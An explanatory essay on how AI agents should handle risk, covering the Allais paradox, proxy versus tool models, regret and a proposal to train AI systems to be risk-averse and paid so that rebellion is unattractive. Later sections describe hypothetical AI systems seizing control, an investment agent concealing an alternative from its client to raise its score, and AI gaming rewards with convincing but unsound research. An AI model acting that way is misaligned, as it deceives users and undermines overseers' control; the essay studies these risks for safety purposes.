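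They illustrate the problem with two diners, Nate and Kate. Both would enjoy a fashionable restaurant that takes no reservations more than twice as much as a mediocre one that does, and both think they have a 50% chance of getting into the fashionable one. Nate takes the chance, while Kate books the mediocre restaurant. Suppose dinner is worth 3 at the fashionable restaurant and 1 at the mediocre one, and going without is worth 0. Trying the fashionable restaurant is then worth 1.5 to Nate, who multiplies the value of dinner by its probability, but only 0.75 to Kate if she squares the probability first. An assistant that knew their tastes and the odds but not their attitudes to risk would choose the same restaurant for both, which would be the wrong choice for one of them.

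In what Clatterbuck and colleagues call the Proxy Agent model, an AI agent represents its user and should reproduce the user's attitude to risk. They favour the alternative, a tool whose attitude to risk the developer sets or tightly limits, but they also give several reasons for the proxy model.

One reason for an AI system to choose as its user would is that it may act as the user's representative. Lawyers and personal assistants act in their clients' place, and other people take what they do as coming from the client. An AI system that sends emails and arranges meetings in a user's name is more like a personal assistant than like a doctor or travel agent, who provides a service without standing in for anyone. If it took gambles that the user never would, it would misrepresent the user. The user would also have some reason to disown the results, whereas people can accept a share of responsibility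 for actions they recognise as their own.

Users may also trust a proxy more and be more satisfied with it, since a cautious user may not trust an agent that takes large risks and a bolder one may find a timid agent frustrating. Clatterbuck and colleagues argue that competence is partly relative to the user, because an agent that handles money well for one person may handle it badly for someone with a different attitude to risk. But trust also depends on evidence, which is harder to compile for a proxy because it behaves differently for each user. A developer can publish the record of a standard travel agent, including how many flights its users missed and how long they waited at airports.

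The remaining reason is that people may care about the risks themselves. Clatterbuck and colleagues imagine a cautious client whose financial adviser secretly stakes her retirement savings on a wild bet and wins, leaving her slightly richer than a safe investment would have. She seems to have lost nothing if her caution was only a strategy for getting money, but she has lost something if she minds having risks taken with her savings.

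This case makes it harder to argue from Buchak's theory to the proxy model. Buchak regards attitudes to risk as strategies for getting what people value, and Clatterbuck and colleagues think this view fits better with letting an assistant use a different strategy. Their conclusion seems too quick. The adviser's bet looks harmless only because we know how it turned out. At the time, the client had to compare a safe investment with a gamble that might have ruined her, and if Buchak is right, no neutral standard made the adviser's ranking better than hers. An adviser who replaces the client's strategy needs some reason to think the new one will serve her better, and a higher average payoff is a reason only for someone who already judges gambles by their average payoffs.

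Sometimes there is such a reason, because a person's attitudes can conflict. Someone who chooses the safest option for every investment will probably retire with much less money, which may be what they were afraid of. A proxy would have to decide whether to follow their caution about this year's returns or about old age.

### Learning a user's attitude to risk

A proxy also has to find out its user's attitude to risk, and much of the third paper by Clatterbuck and colleagues is about how difficult this is. The obvious method is to ask people to choose between gambles, as experimental economists do. A well-known version by Charles Holt and Susan Laury gives people ten choices between option A, which pays $2.00 or $1.60, and option B, which pays $3.85 or $0.10. The chance of the higher prize is the same for both options and rises from 10% in the first choice to 100% in the last. A risk-neutral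 person chooses A four times and then switches to B, and a more cautious person switches later. Between 56% and 81% of participants were risk-averse, depending on the condition.

Clatterbuck and colleagues take findings like this as evidence that people do not maximise expected utility. But the list shows only that most people are not risk-neutral about money, which expected utility theory allows. It also cannot distinguish the two kinds of caution. The square-root agent and Bob would both choose A six times and then switch to B, although only one of them satisfies independence. A proxy that relied on this list alone would have no basis for deciding whether to make the Allais choices for its user.

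The review also raises two general objections to hypothetical gambles. The first is that they predict real choices poorly. Holt and Laury's participants were more cautious when they played for real money, and their caution grew with the stakes, but raising imaginary stakes made little difference. People apparently underestimate how much they will want to avoid risk when real money is at stake.

The second objection is that different methods of measuring caution give different answers. People look much more cautious when selling lottery tickets than when buying them, and pricing a gamble gives different results from choosing between two gambles. Answers also shift with the size of the prizes, the probabilities and whether the question mentions gains or losses. A designer could adjust for a method that made everyone look more cautious, but which of two people looks more cautious also depends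 on the method. A model that fitted such answers closely would mostly be fitting the peculiarities of the questions.

Clatterbuck and colleagues therefore prefer to look at what people do and how they describe themselves in general. An investment agent might study a user's past trades. In a survey of about 22,000 Germans by the economist Thomas Dohmen and others, asking people how willing they were to take risks gave a fairly reliable picture of their general attitude to risk. Related facts, such as smoking and traffic offences, helped to predict how they behaved in experiments with real payoffs.

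The recommended procedure starts by asking users how willing they are to take risks, on a scale from 0 to 10. The developer sorts users into five broad classes and gives each class an agent with a suitable attitude to risk. For an international flight, the agent for someone who answered 0 or 1 might plan to arrive six hours early, while the agent for someone who answered 9 or 10 would allow one hour. The agent then adjusts to the user's behaviour and feedback, but only within its own field. Respondents in Dohmen's survey were fairly consistent across areas of life, and a single underlying trait explained about 60% of the variation, but a person who leaves little time to catch a flight may still be careful with a pension. After a bad result, the agent could tell the user that the chance of it had been 20% and ask whether to keep making decisions like that.

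This is a sensible way to build a travel assistant, but it reveals little about whether a user has the Allais pattern. Someone who scores 3 out of 10 could take both A options, or could take 1A and 2B. Records of real behaviour may not settle the matter either, because they rarely contain matched pairs of choices like Allais's. Questions about hypothetical gambles could settle it, but their answers are the kind of data ranked as least reliable in the review. Clatterbuck and colleagues also advise against assuming any formal theory of risk when modelling a user, because different theories fit different people, and perhaps the same person at different times. If they are right, even Buchak's rule may be too simple to describe the user a proxy is supposed to copy.

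### Paternalism and purified preferences

A designer is not entitled to replace a user's attitude to risk just because it is hard to measure. Clatterbuck and colleagues draw on a standard account of paternalism, which defines it as interfering with someone's ability to set and pursue their own ends, without their consent, because you believe it will benefit them. This gives the designer some reason to leave a user's attitude alone even if it is only a means to other ends, since people also have a claim to choose their means. A serious enough danger can outweigh this reason.

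If a client asks an adviser beforehand to ignore her Allais choices, the adviser can override them without being paternalistic, because she exercised her autonomy in asking. The paternalism objection applies to a system that corrects users' choices without telling them, or that describes its recommendations as what they "really" want.

Bleichrodt and colleagues' correction invites this second description, because it treats the utilities left after removing the weights as the client's own. In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (2016), Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden criticise economists who "purify" people's preferences in this way. They argue that these economists picture each person as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside an error-prone psychology, and try to work out what the inner agent would choose. They see no psychological evidence that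 such an agent exists. If a client's attitudes to chance and to money come from the same mental processes, removing one of them produces a new set of preferences, which the analyst has helped to choose, rather than uncovering an older and truer set.

This criticism is strong against automatic correction but weaker against Savage, who examined his own choices and changed one of them. A system can lay out the hundred tickets and let the user decide without assuming an inner rational agent, as long as it accepts the decision even when the user still wants 1A and 2B.

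Tan Zhi-Xuan and co-authors, in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), doubt that matching preferences is the right goal. They deny that rational agents must maximise expected utility, so their view doesn't support imposing the axioms on AI systems. But they also argue that preferences are a poor stand-in for values, because a ranking of options leaves out the reasons behind it. They would have AI systems follow standards that suit their social role and that the people affected could agree on. A financial assistant would then respect its client's caution as one of several duties of its role, and the same standards might require it to question a choice that rested on a misunderstanding.

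### Risks to other people

Respect for a user's autonomy supports deferring to the user's attitude to risk only when the risks fall on the user. Nobody else has much reason to complain if Kate's assistant books the mediocre restaurant. But if Kate manages her parents' savings, her own attitude to risk does not settle how the assistant should invest them.

Buchak proposes, in work that Clatterbuck and colleagues discuss, that when deciding for another person we should use that person's attitude to risk if we know it, and otherwise assume the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable. For a group, she would use the attitude of its most cautious reasonable member. Her example is a driver who finds that the back seat belts in a carpool are broken. The driver would need everyone's permission to set off anyway, but would not need permission to have them repaired and arrive late, even if all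 the passengers would have preferred to leave on time.

Clatterbuck and colleagues object that this principle accounts for the harm of exposing people to losses but not the harm of depriving them of gains. If Kate's parents would have liked to take more risk, an overcautious assistant deprives them of a chance of a more comfortable old age. Anyone who treats that as the lesser harm is already taking a cautious view. The objection seems right about savings, where gains and losses are the same kind of thing, but it is less persuasive about the seat belts, where the comparison is between an injury and a late start.

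Physical danger to strangers sets a firmer limit. Clatterbuck and colleagues describe a self-driving car whose passenger is extremely averse to being late. The car calculates that driving 30 miles per hour over the speed limit gives her the best chance of arriving on time. Driving at that speed would faithfully follow her aversion to lateness but endanger everyone else on the road.

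## The case for counting regret and certainty as part of the outcome

Savage and Allais disagreed about whether a reasonable person could choose 1A and 2B, but both thought that the choices conflicted with expected utility theory. Some philosophers and economists think the choices need not conflict with it, because Allais's problems describe the prizes in too little detail. Someone who picks 1B and wins nothing has turned down a sure million dollars, while someone who picks 2B and wins nothing would probably have won nothing anyway. *Counterfactual Desirability* (Bradley and Stefánsson 2015) gives the example of a person who chooses an exciting job with a substantial risk of unemployment over a duller but more secure one. If they end up out of work, knowing that they could have had the secure job makes being unemployed worse.

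If "nothing" covers two different outcomes, an AI system could make the Allais choices for its user and still maximise expected utility.

### Allais's problems with a fourth outcome

Let N stand for winning nothing after a long shot, and N* for winning nothing after turning down a sure million. Preferring 1A to 1B now means that

u($1m) > 0.89 u($1m) + 0.10 u($5m) + 0.01 u(N*),

which simplifies to

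0.11 u($1m) > 0.10 u($5m) + 0.01 u(N*).

Preferring 2B to 2A still means that

0.10 u($5m) + 0.01 u(N) > 0.11 u($1m).

When winning nothing counted as the same outcome in both problems, these two inequalities contradicted each other. Their last terms now differ, and both inequalities can hold as long as N* is worse than N. In Savage's table, ticket 100 brings N* under 1B but N under 2B. The two problems therefore no longer offer the same choice on the last eleven tickets, and independence does not require the same answer in both.

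But the amount of regret matters. Suppose that N has a utility of 0 and $5 million has a utility of 1. The middle column below shows how far below N the utility of N* must be for someone to choose 1A and 2B. The last column shows an alternative, in which N and N* are equally bad but a guaranteed $1 million is worth more than $1 million won by luck.

| Utility of $1 million | Extra loss in N* must exceed | Or bonus for certainty must exceed |
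|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.012 |
| 0.5 | 4.5 | 0.045 |

In the bottom row, the regret would have to be more than four times as large as the difference in utility between $5 million and nothing. Few people can regret a choice that much. The bonus for certainty only has to be a hundredth as large as the regret, because someone who picks 1A is sure to receive it, while someone who picks 1B has only a 1% chance of the regret. Peace of mind is therefore a more believable explanation than regret when someone who would gain a lot from the larger prize still picks 1A.

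### Feelings, forgone results and guarantees

In *Risk*, Schwarz distinguishes two ways of adding detail to the outcomes. One is to include the frustration and regret that a person would feel. He points out that this does not always work. Suppose the draw in Allais's choices will take place after your death, and your children will receive the money without learning how it came to them. Nobody will feel any regret, but you might still want the guaranteed sum for them. The other way is to include the fact that you chose a risky option over a safe one, which is true whether or not anyone feels bad about it.

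Economists have mostly studied regret about results. Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026), in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, use a formula based on work by David Bell in 1982. If an option pays y and the alternative would have paid z, its value is

y + 1 − exp(−λ(y − z)),

where a larger λ means stronger regret. They find that the formula can reproduce Kahneman and Tversky's common-ratio choices when λ is, for example, 0.003 or more. But at 0.003, getting nothing when the alternative would have paid $3,000 feels like losing a further $8,100, and missing $4,000 feels like losing about $163,000. The pleasure of having chosen well is never worth more than a dollar. The formula shows that regret can produce the pattern, but nobody would want a financial adviser to use those numbers.

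The calculation also assumes that separate draws settle the two gambles. If a single ticket draw settles both, as in Savage's table, ticket 100 pays nothing under either B option and would have paid $1 million under either A option. The regret is then the same in both problems, and an agent that follows Bell's formula has no reason to switch from 1A to 2B. A system that compared results this way would have to know how the outcomes of its options were linked, even if its user had never thought about it.

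Bradley and Stefánsson's account avoids this difficulty, because in their version winning nothing is worse when the other option was guaranteed to pay. They build on the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, in which people have preferences between propositions. The desirability of a proposition is the average desirability of the ways it could be true, weighted by how likely each is given that the proposition is true. Bradley and Stefánsson add propositions about what would have happened otherwise. The Allais chooser then ranks "I took a risk and won nothing, and would certainly have won something otherwise" below "I took a risk and won nothing, and had no guaranteed alternative".

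They apply the same idea to an example based on the work of the economist Peter Diamond. A hospital has one kidney and two patients, Ann and Bob, with equal claims to it. Many people would rather toss a coin than give the kidney directly to either patient, although one of them gets it either way. If the only outcomes are that Ann gets the kidney or Bob does, no utilities can make the coin toss better than both direct choices. But the patient who loses the toss had a chance, and a person may reasonably care about that. Buchak's rule cannot explain this preference, because it never values a gamble above its best prize.

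Bradley and Stefánsson conclude that a rational agent need not maximise expected utility, and they do not think that they have rescued the theory. In their framework, expected utility theory requires that only what actually happens matters, which the Allais chooser denies. It also requires what happens to be statistically independent of what would have happened otherwise. They find that implausible even as a rule about beliefs. For example, if you know that exactly one of two boxes contains a prize and you open an empty one, you learn that you would have won by opening the other.

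Koch and colleagues reach a more favorable conclusion by defining an outcome as a record of the decision taken and what every available decision would have produced. They prove that preferences based on expected utility satisfy the vNM axioms over these records. The same preferences can violate transitivity if we look only at what the agent ends up with and let the comparison depend on which options are available.

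Satisfying the axioms in this wider sense gives a user less protection. Koch and colleagues discuss an example by Andrew Gelman and Jonas Mikhaeil, in which a player must choose between a one-in-six and a one-in-seven chance of death. The player's utility function counts only the cases where one choice would have saved them and the other would have killed them, and it gives half as much credit when the safer choice saves them. The one-in-six chance therefore scores higher. Koch and colleagues reply that similar weights could suit a judge who minds unnecessary detention more than a missed chance to prevent a crime. That is a fair defence of the mathematics, but a designer would still have to check which kind of case the system faced.

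### Whether the axioms become empty

The usual objection to redescribing outcomes is that it can make any set of choices fit the axioms. The philosopher John Broome illustrates this in *Weighing Goods* (1991) with a man called Maurice, who prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home. These preferences form a cycle, which violates transitivity. But Maurice can say that staying at home is cowardly when he could have gone mountaineering, and so is a different outcome from staying at home when he could have gone to Rome, which removes the cycle. If every such distinction is allowed, no set of choices can violate transitivity or independence.

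Broome, whom Schwarz quotes in *Baccelli and Mongin (and others) on redescribing the outcomes*, limits the distinctions by counting two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. If it is rational to mind having turned down a sure million, N* is a separate outcome and the Allais chooser satisfies independence; if not, the chooser is irrational. Neither case refutes the axiom, but somebody has to decide what it is rational to mind, and that can't be derived from the axioms.

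Bradley and Stefánsson want a further restriction because they think it is too easy to attach a label such as "fair" or "regretted" to an outcome without explaining where the label comes from. In their account, the extra value depends on a stated relation between what happened and what would have happened.

Schwarz rejects all such limits. He would criticise an irrational preference but still let the utility function record it, because someone who acts on that preference is acting sensibly in light of it. He accepts that any behaviour can then fit expected utility theory, and he sees no harm in this for a philosopher studying how goals and beliefs lead to action. Economists who want to predict what people will buy need a more restrictive theory, and he thinks much of the dispute comes from using one name for both projects. Baccelli and Mongin (2021), in *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage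 the Axioms of Decision Theory?*, examine the strategy in the Allais paradox and two other cases. By Schwarz's account, they find it ad hoc and unconnected to the theories that economists have developed for particular violations.

A designer is closer to the economist here. A promise that an AI system will satisfy the axioms means little unless the developer fixes the list of outcomes beforehand, because otherwise the developer can add a new outcome whenever an auditor finds a violation. For instance, a system that adds only N* should stop making Allais-type choices when no option is certain. Kahneman and Tversky's respondents still made such choices. To copy them, the system would need a loss that grew with the chance given up, and the developer would have to measure how fast it grew.

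That measurement is difficult. The standard method is to ask the user which gambles are as good as a given outcome. In *Risk*, Schwarz points out that some of these gambles become impossible once outcomes include how they came about. For example, nobody can offer a coin toss whose prize is "a million dollars received without any risk". Koch and colleagues avoid a similar problem by asking people to rank imaginary policies, such as giving a drug to exactly those patients it would save. Users may find such questions hard to answer.

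### Can one outcome hold an attitude to the whole gamble?

Pettigrew (2015), in *Risk, rationality and expected utility theory*, argues that expected utility theory can accommodate every preference that Buchak's rule permits. He also argues for keeping the theory because expected utilities are better estimates of what options will turn out to be worth. Buchak, in *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, illustrates this second argument with two bets on a fair coin, one paying 100 on heads and the other paying 100 on tails. An expected-utility maximiser values each bet at 50, while someone who squares probabilities values each at 25. However the coin lands, the squared errors add up to 5,000 for the first person and 6,250 for the second. Buchak replies that the argument concerns estimates, and does not show that the second person would ever choose an option that was worse however the coin landed.

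*Buchak on risk and rationality III* (2014) sets out the redescription, which assigns utility to a result together with the act that produced it. This new utility is the result's original utility multiplied by its weight under Buchak's rule and divided by its probability. In the earlier example, with squared probabilities and utilities of 0, 1 and 2, a million dollars won through 1B has a utility of (0.99² − 0.10²)/0.89, or 1.09. Five million has a utility of 2 × 0.10²/0.10, or 0.20. The expected utility of 1B is then 0.89 × 1.09 + 0.10 × 0.20, or about 0.99, the same as its score under Buchak's rule.

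This method escapes the charge of emptiness, because a fixed formula links all the new utilities to the old ones. Buchak had doubted that any redescription could do this consistently, and she grants that Pettigrew's does. But she objects that the new utilities make no sense as values of outcomes. In the example, winning $5 million through 1B is worth less than winning $1 million through it. The order also depends on where the original scale has its zero, which should make no difference:

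| Result of choosing 1B | New utility if nothing is the zero | New utility if $5 million is the zero |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | −3.98 |
| $1 million | 1.09 | −1.09 |
| $5 million | 0.20 | 0 |

Both columns lead to the same choices between gambles, but $5 million is better than $1 million in only one of them. Buchak argues that the new utility mixes up two attitudes, one to the prizes and one to the spread of possibilities in the whole gamble. This objection seems decisive against treating these numbers as a measure of what a user wants. An engineer could still use them to calculate choices, but an auditor would learn more from separate descriptions of the user's utilities and attitude to risk.

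Buchak's book raises a different objection, that utilities should attach only to ends and that an outcome combined with an act is partly a means. *Buchak on risk and rationality III* answers with an argument from the philosopher Bernard Williams, who held that a person may reasonably think a death they cause is worse than the same death caused by someone else. If people can care about how a death came about, it is not obvious why they cannot care about how they got their money. This argument supports adding a simple extra outcome such as N* better than it supports the numbers in the table.

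### A delegated investment

Suppose a client gives an AI system savings to invest for a year. An insured deposit would earn exactly $3,000. A fund has an 80% chance of earning $4,000 and otherwise earns nothing. The client values money in proportion to the amount, but earning nothing after passing up the deposit would be as bad for her as losing a further $2,000. The fund is therefore worth $3,200 − 0.2 × $2,000 = $2,800 to her, and the system chooses the deposit. The next year, the only options are a 25% chance of $3,000 and a 20% chance of $4,000. Neither gain is guaranteed, so the system compares their expected values, $750 and $800, and chooses the 20% chance of $4,000. It has made the common-ratio choices for her while maximising expected utility.

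To count regret, an AI system that invests for a client needs a utility function that includes the options it rejected as well as the client's final balance. An auditor who sees only the balance can't tell how well the system did by its own standard. The designer also has to decide which rejected options count. Some bank will nearly always offer an insured deposit, so a system that considered the whole market would treat almost every failed investment as a sure gain given up. If the system considered only a list supplied by its operator, the operator could add a deposit to make an investment fund look worse and some third product look better.

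The client may also never learn that the deposit existed. If the $2,000 stands for felt regret, she will not feel it, and the fund is worth $3,200 to her. But the system may control what she learns. If it counts only felt regret, it gets its highest score by choosing the fund and not telling her about the deposit. That plan scores 3,200, compared with 3,000 for the deposit and 2,800 for choosing the fund and telling her.

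Counting the loss whether or not she learns of it removes this reason for secrecy. The system then gives up $200 on average to spare her something she might never notice. This is reasonable if she is like Schwarz's dying parent and cares whether anyone gambles with the money, but wasteful if she only wants to avoid feeling bad. The designer could ask her which is true before the system invests anything, and require the system to disclose the main alternatives in either case.

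The designer may not be able to infer the size of the loss from her answers about her own gambles, because here the system, not she, turns down the deposit. She might blame herself less for the system's choice than for her own, or resent it more. The designer would have to ask her about choices that someone else makes for her.

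## The case for choosing an AI system's attitude to risk on grounds of safety

An AI adviser takes its attitude to risk from the client whether it copies, corrects or reinterprets the client's choices. A developer could instead choose the attitude for its effects, regardless of what the client prefers or the axioms allow. These effects may be losses to users and bystanders, or an attempt by the AI system to escape its developer's control.

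### A limited range of risk profiles

The alternative to the Proxy Agent model that Clatterbuck and colleagues describe is the Off-the-Shelf Tool model, in which an AI agent is an instrument for getting good results. The developer builds a few versions with different attitudes to risk, tests them and publishes how each performed. Users then choose a version, much as savers choose from the funds in a pension plan. Clatterbuck and colleagues reproduce a table from the broker Charles Schwab that shows how $10,000 would have grown between 1970 and 2014 in three model portfolios:

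| Portfolio | Share in stocks | Final value | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 30% | $389,519 | 14.0% |
| Moderate | 60% | $676,126 | 32.3% |
| Aggressive | 80% | $892,028 | 44.4% |

A saver can use this table without answering questions about imaginary lotteries, and the broker doesn't need to know the saver's utility function. The experts also limit the range, since no portfolio is all stocks or all bonds. But how they present the figures may still affect the choice. Someone who reads the column of final values first might pick a different portfolio from someone who starts with the losses.

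The model is not designed to reproduce a user's Allais choices. Someone who would take 1A and 2B gets whichever fixed profile they pick, and the developer could base that profile on expected utility, on Buchak's rule or on neither. A developer could also compromise between a fixed menu and a faithful copy of the user by copying users' attitudes within limits, or by starting every agent from the same default and letting it adjust slightly. Another compromise would be to make an agent more cautious with large sums than with small ones.

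Developers who set the range of risk attitudes that users can choose from are responsible for that range. Clatterbuck and colleagues apply the usual distinction between negligence and recklessness. Developers are negligent if they release an investment agent without finding out what risks it takes, and reckless if they know that the agent may put a client's savings into lottery tickets and release it without adequate precautions. Users who make an informed choice from the range take on some of the responsibility.

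Users who are asked to approve an agent's plans must have a real choice. In 2018, one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a pedestrian while a test driver was supervising it. The car warned her only 0.2 seconds before the impact, and Uber had disabled an automatic braking system that she believed was working. Prosecutors charged only the driver. Clatterbuck and colleagues conclude that developers should not try to escape liability by asking users to approve an agent's plans at the last second. An investment agent that asked for approval moments before a trade would raise the same problem.

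The best argument for the tool model may be that we can learn little from individual preferences about what happens when millions use similar agents. If many of those agents took more risk than most people do, they could drive up prices through speculation and force cautious people to take more risk to participate. Clatterbuck and colleagues compare this with Chicago traffic moving 20 miles per hour over the limit, where a careful driver may have to speed to keep up. A developer can consider such effects when setting the range, whereas an agent that copies one user has no reason to.

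### Giving an AI system something to lose

In Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), the philosophers Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill consider a more extreme danger, that a misaligned AI system, one pursuing goals its developers did not intend, might try to take control from humans. Their example is a system that wants to make paperclips. If it started making them openly, its developers would modify it or shut it down, so it might have little to lose by trying to take control.

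Thornley and MacAskill propose to pay AI systems for their work and, subject to some vetting, let them spend the money as they like. A misaligned system would then lose its income if it rebelled and failed. But a risk-neutral system that thought it had a 50% chance of seizing the universe would cooperate only if it were paid more than half the universe. They therefore suggest training AI systems to be risk-averse about resources such as money and computing power.

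They recommend constant absolute risk aversion, or CARA, which assigns wealth w the utility

u(w) = 1 − exp(−αw).

Here w is the AI's wealth in dollars, including the present value of the payments it expects, and α sets how cautious it is. Zero wealth has a utility of 0, and no amount of wealth has a utility above 1.

With α = 0.01, $100 has a utility of 1 − exp(−1), or about 0.632. A coin flip for $100 or nothing then has an expected utility of about 0.316, the same as getting about $38 for certain. This AI would take a sure $40 over the flip, as many people would.

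It would make the same choice if it already had $1,000. The extra money would shrink all differences in utility by the same factor, exp(−10), so the ranking would stay the same. By contrast, the square-root agent described earlier values the flip at $25 when it has nothing and at about $49 when it has $1,000. An AI like that would become more willing to take risks as its savings grew, which is what Thornley and MacAskill want to avoid.

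### Why $394 is enough

Suppose the AI thinks a rebellion has a 50% chance of success and would leave it with nothing if it failed. Since no fortune has a utility above 1, the expected utility of rebelling cannot exceed 0.5, even if the prize is the whole universe. The developer offers x dollars for cooperation, but the AI thinks there is only a 51% chance that the developer will pay. Cooperation is at least as good as rebellion, whatever the size of the prize, if

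0.51 × [1 − exp(−0.01x)] ≥ 0.5.

Rearranging gives exp(−0.01x) ≤ 1/51, so x must be at least 100 × ln 51, or about $393.18. Forethought rounds this up to $394. If the AI discounts future payments at 10% a year, a wage of about 10 cents a day is worth about the same to it. A risk-neutral AI facing the same odds would demand about 98% of whatever it could seize.

More generally, if p is the chance of payment and q the chance of a successful rebellion, the necessary payment is (1/α) × ln[p/(p − q)]. The table keeps q at 50%:

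| Chance that the developer pays | Payment if α = 0.01 | Payment if α = 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | $81 | $0.8 million |
| 60% | $179 | $1.8 million |
| 51% | $393 | $3.9 million |
| 50% or less | no sum is certain to be enough | no sum is certain to be enough |

This agent is strange, but it satisfies all four axioms, because CARA is just a type of utility function. In Allais's problems, an agent with α = 0.01 takes 1A and 2A, because it values $1 million almost as much as $5 million. With α = 0.000001, $1 million has about 64% of the utility of $5 million, so the agent takes 1B and 2B. Like any expected-utility maximiser, a CARA agent never takes both 1A and 2B.

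A choice between a 51% chance of payment and a 50% chance of gaining the universe by rebelling resembles Allais's second problem. People often accept a slightly lower chance of a larger prize in that problem, and an AI that did the same here would rebel.

### Why not a rank-dependent rule

A developer could not rely on an AI with the Allais pattern to stay cautious if a guaranteed payment were no longer available. The AI might seem safe because it would put a high value on a payment that was guaranteed.

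Suppose an AI follows Buchak's rule and gives each probability p a weight equal to the average of p and p². A successful rebellion has a utility of 1, a failed one has 0 and the developer's payment has 0.87. The AI is sure that the developer will pay and thinks a rebellion has a 90% chance of success. Payment scores 0.87 and rebellion scores 0.855, so the AI cooperates.

If there is also a 60% chance that the company will collapse first and leave the AI with nothing, whatever it does, the chance of payment falls to 40% and the chance of a successful rebellion to 36%. Payment then scores 0.2436 and rebellion 0.2448, so the AI rebels. These are the common-ratio choices with much higher stakes. An expected-utility maximiser with the same utilities would rebel in both cases, but the developer could learn from the first case that the payment was too low.

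Forethought's own reasons for preferring CARA are more general. It notes in an appendix that rank-dependent rules violate the vNM axioms, which may expose an agent to money pumps. It adds that a CARA agent's choice between two options stays the same if we add the same independent gamble to both. A trainer can therefore tell whether the AI has chosen correctly without knowing how much wealth it has, what it expects to earn or whether it counts payments to other copies of itself as its own. With a rank-dependent rule, uncertainty about any of these could change the correct answer.

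Forethought also values the upper limit on utility, because without one some prize would always be large enough to make the AI rebel. This is a good reason to prefer CARA to the square root of wealth, but it does not count against Buchak's rule, which could use the same utility function.

### Whether the preference would survive reflection

Forethought concedes that preferring a 51% chance of $394 to a 50% chance of the universe seems unwise. A sophisticated AI might agree and abandon its caution. Thornley and MacAskill reply that it is hard to see what would prompt this, since CARA has none of the defects that usually count against a set of preferences. It satisfies the axioms and so avoids the usual money pumps. It also handles repeated gambles consistently, since a CARA agent that rejects each of several independent gambles also rejects the whole set.

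This removes only one kind of reason for the AI to change its attitude to risk. The axioms permit α = 0.01, but they also permit risk neutrality, so they give the AI no reason to keep its caution. People sometimes give up consistent preferences that get in the way of something they care about. Suppose the AI wants as many paperclips as possible on average, and each extra dollar buys the same number. Being cautious about money would then get it fewer paperclips on average, and it could work this out.

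Forethought answers that training would probably change the goal as well. An AI that valued paperclips in this way, understood what money could buy and acted on its values would be risk-neutral about money. Training it to be risk-averse must therefore change its values, its understanding or its rationality. Lasting ignorance or irrationality would make the AI perform badly elsewhere in training, so a change of values seems most likely. Thornley and MacAskill present this as a conjecture, and their case for stability depends heavily on it.

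### How cautious, and about what

A developer could make the AI too cautious. Suppose it can cooperate for a 51% chance of $394 or steal $10 with a 99% chance of success. With a risk-aversion parameter of α = 0.01 it cooperates, but with α above about 0.07 it steals, because it values money beyond the first $10 so little. An AI with α = 0.000001 is almost risk-neutral about sums of $1,000 and would need about $3.9 million to outweigh a 50% chance of the universe. Forethought considers even this affordable for a very capable system, since it comes to about $1,000 a day. The developer therefore doesn't have to set α precisely.

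The caution applies only to the AI's own resources. Forethought compares such systems to hedge fund traders, who are mostly risk-averse about their own money but whose bonuses encourage them to take more risk with the fund's. Suppose an investment agent has α = 0.01. Its developer could pay it nothing if its client gains nothing, $28.77 if the client gains $5,000 and $69.31 if the client gains $10,000. These payments have utilities of 0, 0.25 and 0.5 to the agent, so it does best by maximising the client's average gain.

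A different pay scale could reward an AI adviser for following the client's own attitude to risk, including Allais choices. A developer could therefore use CARA to discourage rebellion and still have to settle whether the adviser should copy or correct the choices of a client who would choose 1A and 2B.

### Objections to paying for cooperation

The scheme works only while the AI thinks payment is more likely than a successful rebellion. An AI that was sure of receiving $800 would rebel only if it put its chance of success above about 99.97%, but an extremely powerful system might be that confident. Forethought accepts this, but hopes that developers could first pay less powerful systems to reveal their goals and help with research on aligning their successors.

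Critics worry that cautious systems would take the money and wait until they were strong enough to win. Some would prefer a risk-neutral system that rebelled early and failed, since that would give the world a clear warning. Proponents reply that an attempt serious enough to alarm people could also succeed. A developer could get evidence more safely by giving an AI some money, telling it to donate the money to a particular charity and promising not to punish it for doing something else. The critics are probably right that a failed takeover would persuade more people than such a test, but relying on one would be very dangerous.

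Another objection is that a developer can reward only what it can check. If it pays for alignment research whenever a plan looks convincing, the AI has a reason to write convincing plans, whether or not they would work. Thornley and MacAskill suggest paying a basic wage for good conduct and adding a bonus years later, once the developer can judge the research. With a five-year delay, the $394 becomes about $633. This gives the AI a reason to do sound research, provided it expects the developer to survive, recognise good work and keep its promise.

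If a few hundred dollars can secure an AI's cooperation, outsiders might try to buy it too, but they would gain little by offering more. Such an AI will choose the developer's offer of $394 if it thinks the developer has a 51% chance of paying and a rival has a 50% chance, however much the rival offers. The AI also has reason to trust the developer's offer more, because the developer can build up a record of paying and the rival's offer might be a test that the developer has set.

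Threats are harder to deal with, because CARA utility has an upper limit but no lower one. Forethought describes an AI that likes blue paperclips and dislikes red ones. If α = 0.01, 2,000 red paperclips and no blue ones have a utility of 1 − exp(20), or about −485 million. The AI would give up a near-certainty of any number of blue paperclips to avoid a one-in-100-million chance of that outcome. An outsider who could credibly threaten the AI with something it hated might have considerable power over it. The developer could promise to compensate the AI for threats it reported, but this would work only if compensation could offset the harm.

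For the same reason, Thornley and MacAskill advise against giving a CARA agent the unconstrained goal of maximising human welfare. Such a system might refuse a very beneficial instruction because of a tiny risk of a hellish future, or even try to drive humanity extinct to prevent that future. They would instead combine CARA with goals such as following instructions within fixed rules. This serious restriction suggests that a developer needs to know a good deal about an AI's goals before making it cautious.

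### Training the attitude

One proposed training method is to offer the AI real gambles, reward it for choosing as the intended utility function would, and let it spend the winnings. Forethought's example is a choice between $4 for certain and a 50% chance of $10. With α = 0.01, the gamble is worth about $4.88, so the AI should take it. If the sums are ten times larger, the gamble is worth about $38, so the AI should take the sure $40. A system that had only learned to choose the sure option would wrongly take the $4 in the first case.

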